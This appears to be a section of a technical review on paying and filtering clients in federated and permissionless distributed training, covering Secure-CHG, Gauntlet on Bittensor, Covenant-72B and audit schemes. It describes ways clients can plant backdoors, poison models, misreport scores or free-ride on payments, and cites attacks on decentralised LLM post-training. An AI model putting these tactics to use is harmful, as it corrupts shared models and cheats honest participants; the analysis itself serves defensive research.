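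Even scoring rules that do work with updates can favour a client that predicts the consensus. Dorner and colleagues exclude clients that know more about the true average than they could learn from their own data. Without that exclusion, the imitator in the earlier five-client example, which guessed the average update without training, would pay no penalty and would receive 0.625C from the others, more than any honest client would receive.

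KFCA has a similar weakness. It assumes that a lazy client sends zeros or random signs, not a prediction based on past rounds. The combined update is less noisy than a single client's, so a good prediction of it could have more correct signs than honest training would produce. If 90% of the predicted signs were right, the lazy client would earn 0.16 per parameter, twice as much as an honest one.

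If a client could prove cryptographically that it had run the agreed training program on a particular dataset, this would stop ACE, but the dataset could still be copied, mislabelled or invented.

Truthful rules also deter only clients that care enough about the payment. Sim and colleagues note that a score based on validation accuracy may not penalise a client for adding a backdoor. Their own score, which uses the model's probabilities, should fall on average if a client adds one, but a client with an outside reason to do so might accept the loss. Zheng and colleagues leave open how to deal with a client that wants both a higher score and a damaged model.

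## Systems that filter and pay clients from the same measurements

A client that wants both more money and a damaged model is most dangerous when one score decides both its pay and its influence. RFFL, which weights updates by their senders' reputations, already works partly like this. A single score is appealing because the server measures each client only once and never pays for an update it has thrown away. A client also has to keep helping the model, at least by the server's measure, to keep earning.

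When the same score sets a client's payment and the weight of its updates, a client that manipulates the score gains both money and influence over the model. Suppose ten clients have equal scores and one finds a way to raise its score fivefold. Its share of the money rises from 10% to 36%, and so does the weight of its next update, which gives it more than three times the influence if it also wants to plant a backdoor. If the score misjudges an honest client, that client goes unpaid and the model doesn't benefit from its data.

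### Secure-CHG

*Secure-CHG* (Che, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a weakness in defences that compare updates. Honest updates shrink as training nears its end, so malicious updates kept equally small become hard to tell from noise. In the paper's main test, Multi-Krum contained an attack for about 20 rounds and then stopped working.

Their remedy uses "hardness", the current model's loss on a client's own data. Once the model is good, honest clients should have a loss near zero. A client with false labels should still have a high loss, because the model keeps disagreeing with those labels. Each client k reports its hardness hₖ along with its update and gₖ, the gradient of the network's last layer. The server then does the following:

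1. While the model is improving quickly, it removes updates that point more than 90° away from the average, then those with the most unusual last-layer gradients. It skips both filters once the improvement in a round falls below half the recent average.
2. It multiplies each remaining client's gradient by its hardness: xₖ = hₖgₖ.
3. It values a group S of clients at U(S) = ‖x̄‖² − ‖x̄ₛ − x̄‖², where x̄ is the average of x over all clients and x̄ₛ the average over the group. A closed formula gives each client's Shapley value without testing every group.
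4. It converts these values into weights for the average, drops clients with low values and adjusts the rest by reputation.

Che and colleagues treat the weights as the reward and don't specify any payment in money, though a federation could pay clients in proportion to the weights.

Suppose four clients send the same last-layer gradient of 1 late in training. Three are honest and have a hardness of 0.1 each. The fourth is an attacker with false labels and a hardness of 1. The honest clients get Shapley values of 0.056 each and the attacker gets −0.064, so the server can remove the attacker. But if the attacker reports a hardness of 0.1, all four clients get the same Shapley value. The server can't check the reported hardness without the client's data.

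Che and colleagues' score also rewards conformity, the bias they criticise in cosine similarity, because it is highest for groups whose average matches everyone's. A hospital that treats a rare disease may have both an unusual gradient and a high loss, so it could look like an attacker. Che and colleagues leave for future work the question of how to tell honest but difficult data from malicious data.

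The main test used CIFAR-10 and ten clients, two of which labelled dogs as cats. The table gives averages over the last 30 of 50 rounds.

| Defence | Accuracy | Accuracy on dogs | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 60.5% | 19.5% | 47.1% |
| Median | 60.5% | 28.0% | 34.8% |
| Multi-Krum | 61.1% | 27.6% | 42.0% |
| FLTrust | 62.4% | 19.9% | 50.8% |
| Secure-CHG, early filters only | 61.3% | 35.8% | 33.1% |
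| Secure-CHG, contribution score only | 52.6% | 0.0% | 67.3% |
| Secure-CHG, complete | 60.5% | 49.9% | 18.8% |

The contribution score on its own did worse than no defence. Attackers built up high scores early in training, which gave them more weight, and the final model almost never recognised a dog. The early filters prevented this, and the complete system had by far the lowest attack success in the table.

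The results on other data were mixed. On medical images, the attack succeeded 8.9% of the time against Secure-CHG and 9.5% against plain averaging, so there was little to defend against. On photos of defects in steel, Secure-CHG reduced attack success from 40.8% to 24.9%, but the median gave a more accurate model. A backdoor with a small square trigger worked 9.4% of the time against Secure-CHG, compared with 23.4% against plain averaging and 20.3% against the trimmed mean. The abstract also claims a 2.3-fold reduction in backdoor success relative to Krum, but the backdoor test didn't include Krum, and the figure seems to come from the test with dogs and cats.

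No attacker in these tests targeted the score. The threat model includes "incentive theft" and an attacker that behaves well until the server trusts it, but the experiments cover only swapped labels and the one backdoor. An attacker that waits is worth testing because reputation adds to a client's weight and keeps 90% of its old value each round. A client with twice the average reputation could stop contributing and still have some weight for six more rounds.

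Paying clients according to these weights would also be harsh. Before normalising, the server subtracts 99% of the lowest score from every client's score, then drops any client left with less than half the average. If nine clients score 0.051 and the tenth scores 0.050, the nine are left with 0.0015 each and the tenth with 0.0005. The tenth client is dropped and would be paid nothing for that round, although its score was only 2% lower, which could easily be due to chance.

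### Gauntlet: paying anonymous participants

Filtering and paying clients is harder in an open network, because anyone can join under any number of names without signing a contract. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes Gauntlet, a system that has paid participants in such a network for training language models. It runs on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people in its own cryptocurrency, TAO.

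Gauntlet's clients bring computing power, not private data. They train on public text, so a scorer can test their updates on the same text. This scorer, called a validator, does the following:

1. **Quick checks.** It checks that each client submitted its update on time and in the right format. Each client also sends a few parameter values from its copy of the model, and the validator calculates

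   sync score = (1/(αN)) Σ |validator's value − client's value|

   where N is the number of values and α is the step size. Every parameter moves by α in each round, so the score estimates how many rounds the client's copy is out of step. A score above 3 fails.

2. **Loss before and after.** For a few randomly chosen clients, it uses a test like Zeno's to measure how much the update Δ improves the model θ on random text:

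   loss score = L(θ) − L(θ − βΔ)

   Here L is the loss, and β is smaller than the normal step because a single client's update is noisy.

3. **Long-term ranking.** Loss scores vary widely between rounds, but the order of the clients is more stable. The validator ranks the clients it has just tested and updates their ratings with OpenSkill, a system for rating players in multiplayer games.

4. **Copying.** Each client has to train on text assigned to it for that round. The validator compares the client's loss scores on assigned and random text and updates a running average:

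   μ ← γμ + (1 − γ) × sign(loss score on assigned text − loss score on random text)

   Each failed quick check multiplies μ by 0.75.

5. **Payment.** A client's score s is μ times its rating, and its share of the money is

   (s − lowest score)² / Σ (each client's score − lowest score)²

6. **Aggregation.** The 15 clients with the highest scores get equal weight, and the rest have no influence on the model. The system rescales the 15 updates to the same length, averages them and keeps only the sign of each parameter's change.

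If an honest client does better on its assigned text in 80% of tests, its μ settles near 0.6. A client that copies another client's update should do better on its assigned text only about half the time, so its μ, and therefore its score, stays near zero. The check should also catch a client that predicts the next combined update, as in ACE, because the prediction doesn't depend on the assigned text.

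However, the formula considers only which gain is larger and ignores the size of the difference. A client could copy an update and then train briefly on its assigned text. If the copied part lowers the loss by 0.010 on any text and the brief training lowers it by another 0.001 on the assigned text, the client passes, at least when the test isn't too noisy. One person could also run several identities, train once on all the text assigned to them and submit almost the same update from each. Lidin and colleagues tested neither strategy. Their simulation had three clients, none of which tried to cheat: an ordinary one, one that trained on twice as much text and one that had fallen three rounds behind. The ratings put these in the right order.

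### Do squared rewards stop people splitting up?

Squaring the scores is meant to discourage people from registering many weak clients. Suppose a client's score, measured from the lowest score, is proportional to its computing power. Someone with ten graphics processors (GPUs) can register one client with a score of 10, which squares to 100, or ten clients with a score of 1 each, whose squares add up to 10.

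But scores depend on rankings and may not be proportional to computing power. Splitting a large client into ten is profitable if each small client keeps more than 32% of the large client's score, because 10 × 0.32² is slightly more than 1. For a split into two, the threshold is 71%. The simulation compared only two amounts of text, so it doesn't establish whether real clients stay below these thresholds. Identities that share one update could avoid the penalty, since each could score nearly as much as a single large client.

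Subtracting the lowest score can also let an owner earn more by registering a useless client. If three clients score 10, 8 and 6, they receive 80%, 20% and nothing. If the third client's owner registers a fourth client that scores 0, the shares become 50%, 32%, 18% and nothing, so the owner gains 18% of the money. This works only if the new client's score is below everyone else's and registration costs less than the gain.

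### The first paid run

The first full run trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters over 20,000 rounds. Validators tested five clients per round. Anyone could join without approval, using a standard training program or an altered one.

The finished model did about as well as one that Lidin and colleagues trained conventionally for the same number of steps. Both scored 51.0% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, and their scores on two other tests differed by at most half a point. The comparison favours Gauntlet, because its clients may have processed up to 200 billion tokens (word pieces), while the conventional model used 120 billion. The extra text is still a good sign for the incentives. The loss fell faster than in conventional training during the first half of the run, which suggests that some clients did more than the standard program required or tuned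 it well.

Lidin and colleagues admit two remaining dangers. A client may do harm that the scores don't detect, and a single extreme update may damage the model before the client's score falls. A backdoor is an example of the first danger.

The second danger has already caused trouble. According to Learn Bittensor, a site that explains the network, somebody disrupted the whole project one Christmas Day by sending updates with enormous values. The developers spent 48 hours fixing the problem and strengthened the defences. Rescaling every update to the same length now limits such attacks. This suits Gauntlet because the clients' text is close to IID, so updates from honest clients should have similar lengths.

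### Covenant-72B

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) then used Gauntlet to train a model 60 times larger, with 72 billion parameters, on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Participation was again open, but each client was expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs, which together cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. In each round, clients trained for 20 minutes and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates.

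Covenant-72B, which strangers trained over ordinary internet connections, answered 67.1% of questions correctly on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in data centres on nearly twice as much text and released in 2023, scored 65.6%. On HellaSwag, Covenant-72B scored 80.6% and Llama 2 70B scored 84.3%.

According to the report's appendix on participation, an average of 24.4 clients submitted an update in each round, and Gauntlet used 16.9 of these updates. The limit of 20 per round explains only part of the gap, since the average was about three below the limit. Lidin and colleagues mention failed checks, poor updates and suspected copying as reasons for rejection, but they don't count the cases of each, so readers can't tell how many honest clients Gauntlet rejected or how many copiers it accepted.

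They also counted at least 70 identities over the whole run. They call this a lower bound on the number of participants because an identity can change owners. But one owner can also hold several identities, so there could be fewer than 70 participants.

### Does a good model mean the payments were fair?

Covenant-72B is strong evidence that Gauntlet can keep harmful updates from ruining a large model. It is much weaker evidence that Gauntlet's payments are secure, because a client can earn money by imitating the average update without harming the model. If three of 15 equally paid clients did this, they would collect a fifth of the money for no useful work.

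To test whether payments are fair, researchers would need to know what some clients had actually done. They could add clients with known computing power to a live run, including a few that cheat, and compare each client's work with its pay. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, Lidin and colleagues couldn't measure how much text each client had processed.

Payments also depend on who does the scoring. Bittensor's validators put up a stake of cryptocurrency, which they can lose for dishonest or faulty work. The network gives more weight to validators with larger stakes. In the 2025 version of Gauntlet, the validator with the largest stake also supplied the reference model and the list of 15 clients to aggregate, so it had much of the power of an ordinary central server.

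*Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) analysed 121,567 accounts across Bittensor's 64 projects, known as subnets, up to February 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of accounts held about 90% of the stake. The rewards of "miners", who do the AI work, correlated more strongly with their own stakes (0.50 to 0.80) than with their performance ratings (0.10 to 0.30).

These figures don't show that Gauntlet paid its clients badly. They cover every kind of project on the network, predate a major change to its rules, and measure performance by validators' ratings rather than an independent test. Lui and Sun also work for FLock.io, another company in decentralised AI. Still, a payment system with a sensible scoring formula can fail because of those who do the scoring.

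Validators can also free-ride by repeating scores that another validator published earlier instead of running the tests. *BT Consensus based Weights*, a paper on Bittensor's website, points out that this copying creates agreement among validators, which doesn't mean the miners' scores are fair. Rewarding validators for agreement therefore has the same weakness as rewarding clients for resembling the average.

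The arrangement behind Covenant-72B broke down soon after the model was finished. On April 9, 2026, Covenant AI, the company that led the project, announced that it was leaving Bittensor, as The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reported. Its founder, Sam Dare, accused Jacob Steeves, Bittensor's co-founder and Dare's co-author on the Gauntlet paper, of controlling the network in practice and suspending payments to Covenant's subnets. Steeves denied suspending them, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*. Whoever is right, clients needed to trust the people who controlled the payments as well as the formula that divided them. Bittensor's currency fell 15% within two hours of the announcement, which would have reduced the value of any rewards clients still held.

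### Later attacks on similar systems

There seems to be no published study in which outsiders attack Gauntlet and measure the effect on payments. The closest work is on attacks against other kinds of decentralised training.

*Hail to the Thief* (2025) studies language models that learn from answers generated by many participants, with a reward for good answers. Attackers could poison the other participants' models just by sharing malicious answers. The proposed defences check how probable an answer is under the model, or use another language model to judge it. They had stop rates of up to 100% against most attacks, but couldn't reliably distinguish honest long answers from ones made long to waste resources, a problem that a cap on length would solve.

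In other systems, each participant holds only some of the model's layers. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (2026) describes an attacker that controls one section in the middle of the model and never sees the text going in or coming out. The attacker prepares a backdoored copy in advance and uses it to plant the backdoor gradually during training. *SENTINEL* (2026) proposes a way to check participants in these systems and reports F1 scores above 0.90 against attacks meant to disrupt training. Neither paper tests whether a participant could get paid for work it hadn't done.

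### Proofs, deposits and audits

Gauntlet estimates whether an update is useful. A federation could instead check whether a client did the computation it promised. In proof of learning, the client records its progress, and a checker repeats some of the steps to see whether it gets the same results. In refereed delegation, at least two parties run the same program. If their results differ, a referee finds the first step on which they disagree and repeats only that step.

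These methods can catch a client that invents its update, including one that uses ACE. Lidin and colleagues object that the methods also prevent clients from improving on the standard program. A Gauntlet client may earn more by using more text or better settings, but a strict checker would reject its work. Different hardware can also give slightly different results, so the checker needs either carefully controlled software or some tolerance for these differences, which a dishonest client might exploit. According to *SENTINEL*, checks based on saved copies of the model don't work against the attacks it describes on systems that divide the model between participants.

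Checking can take little computation when the task is narrow. The team behind Gauntlet has built a system that pays participants to generate answers for training. Templar Research's *grail-v0* describes a proof that the answers came from the right version of the model. A validator is meant to check this proof far faster than participants can generate the answers. But the proof doesn't show that an answer is useful, so the validator has to test that separately.

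Deposits make checking cheaper, because the server can check a few clients and punish cheats heavily. Suppose a client saves g by skipping a round's work, an audit catches it with probability p, and it then loses both the saving and a deposit D. Cheating doesn't pay if

D > g × (1 − p)/p

If the server repeats the work of one client in 20, it needs about 5% more computing power, and the deposit D must be more than 19 times g, the amount a client saves by cheating. A client that would save $10 must therefore deposit more than $190, or more than $390 if the audit recognises only half of the cheats it examines.

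Large deposits keep out people with little money, and an honest client that fails an audit because of a hardware fault may lose its whole deposit. A network also needs a reliable way to decide who has cheated. *MAGNET* (2026) describes a network for decentralised training that takes the deposits of participants who misbehave. Its developers have tested the parts of the software separately, but not on a public network where people try to cheat.

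| Method | What it checks | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauntlet's tests | Whether an update helps, and helps more on assigned text | A few loss tests for each client examined | Copied work with a little real training added |
| Proof of learning | Whether the client ran the agreed program | Repeating the steps checked | False or worthless data |
| Refereed delegation | Whether separate runs give the same result | At least twice the computing power | Collusion between everyone who runs the program |
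| Deposits | Nothing on their own | Money tied up, and losses from false accusations | Whatever the accompanying check misses |
| Audits of data | Whether the data is real and correctly labelled | Experts' time and access to private records | Cheating that leaves no trace in the records |

Most of these checks are easier in an open network that trains on public text than in a federation of hospitals. A validator in the open network can assign text to a client and repeat the client's work. A hospital federation's server can't assign patients or see their records, so it would need a cryptographic proof or an auditor allowed to work inside the hospital. The auditor could compare a sample of records with the training data, then rerun a randomly chosen round on the hospital's computers. That would be slow and expensive, but ten hospitals that know one another could agree to it in a contract, unlike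 Gauntlet's anonymous clients.
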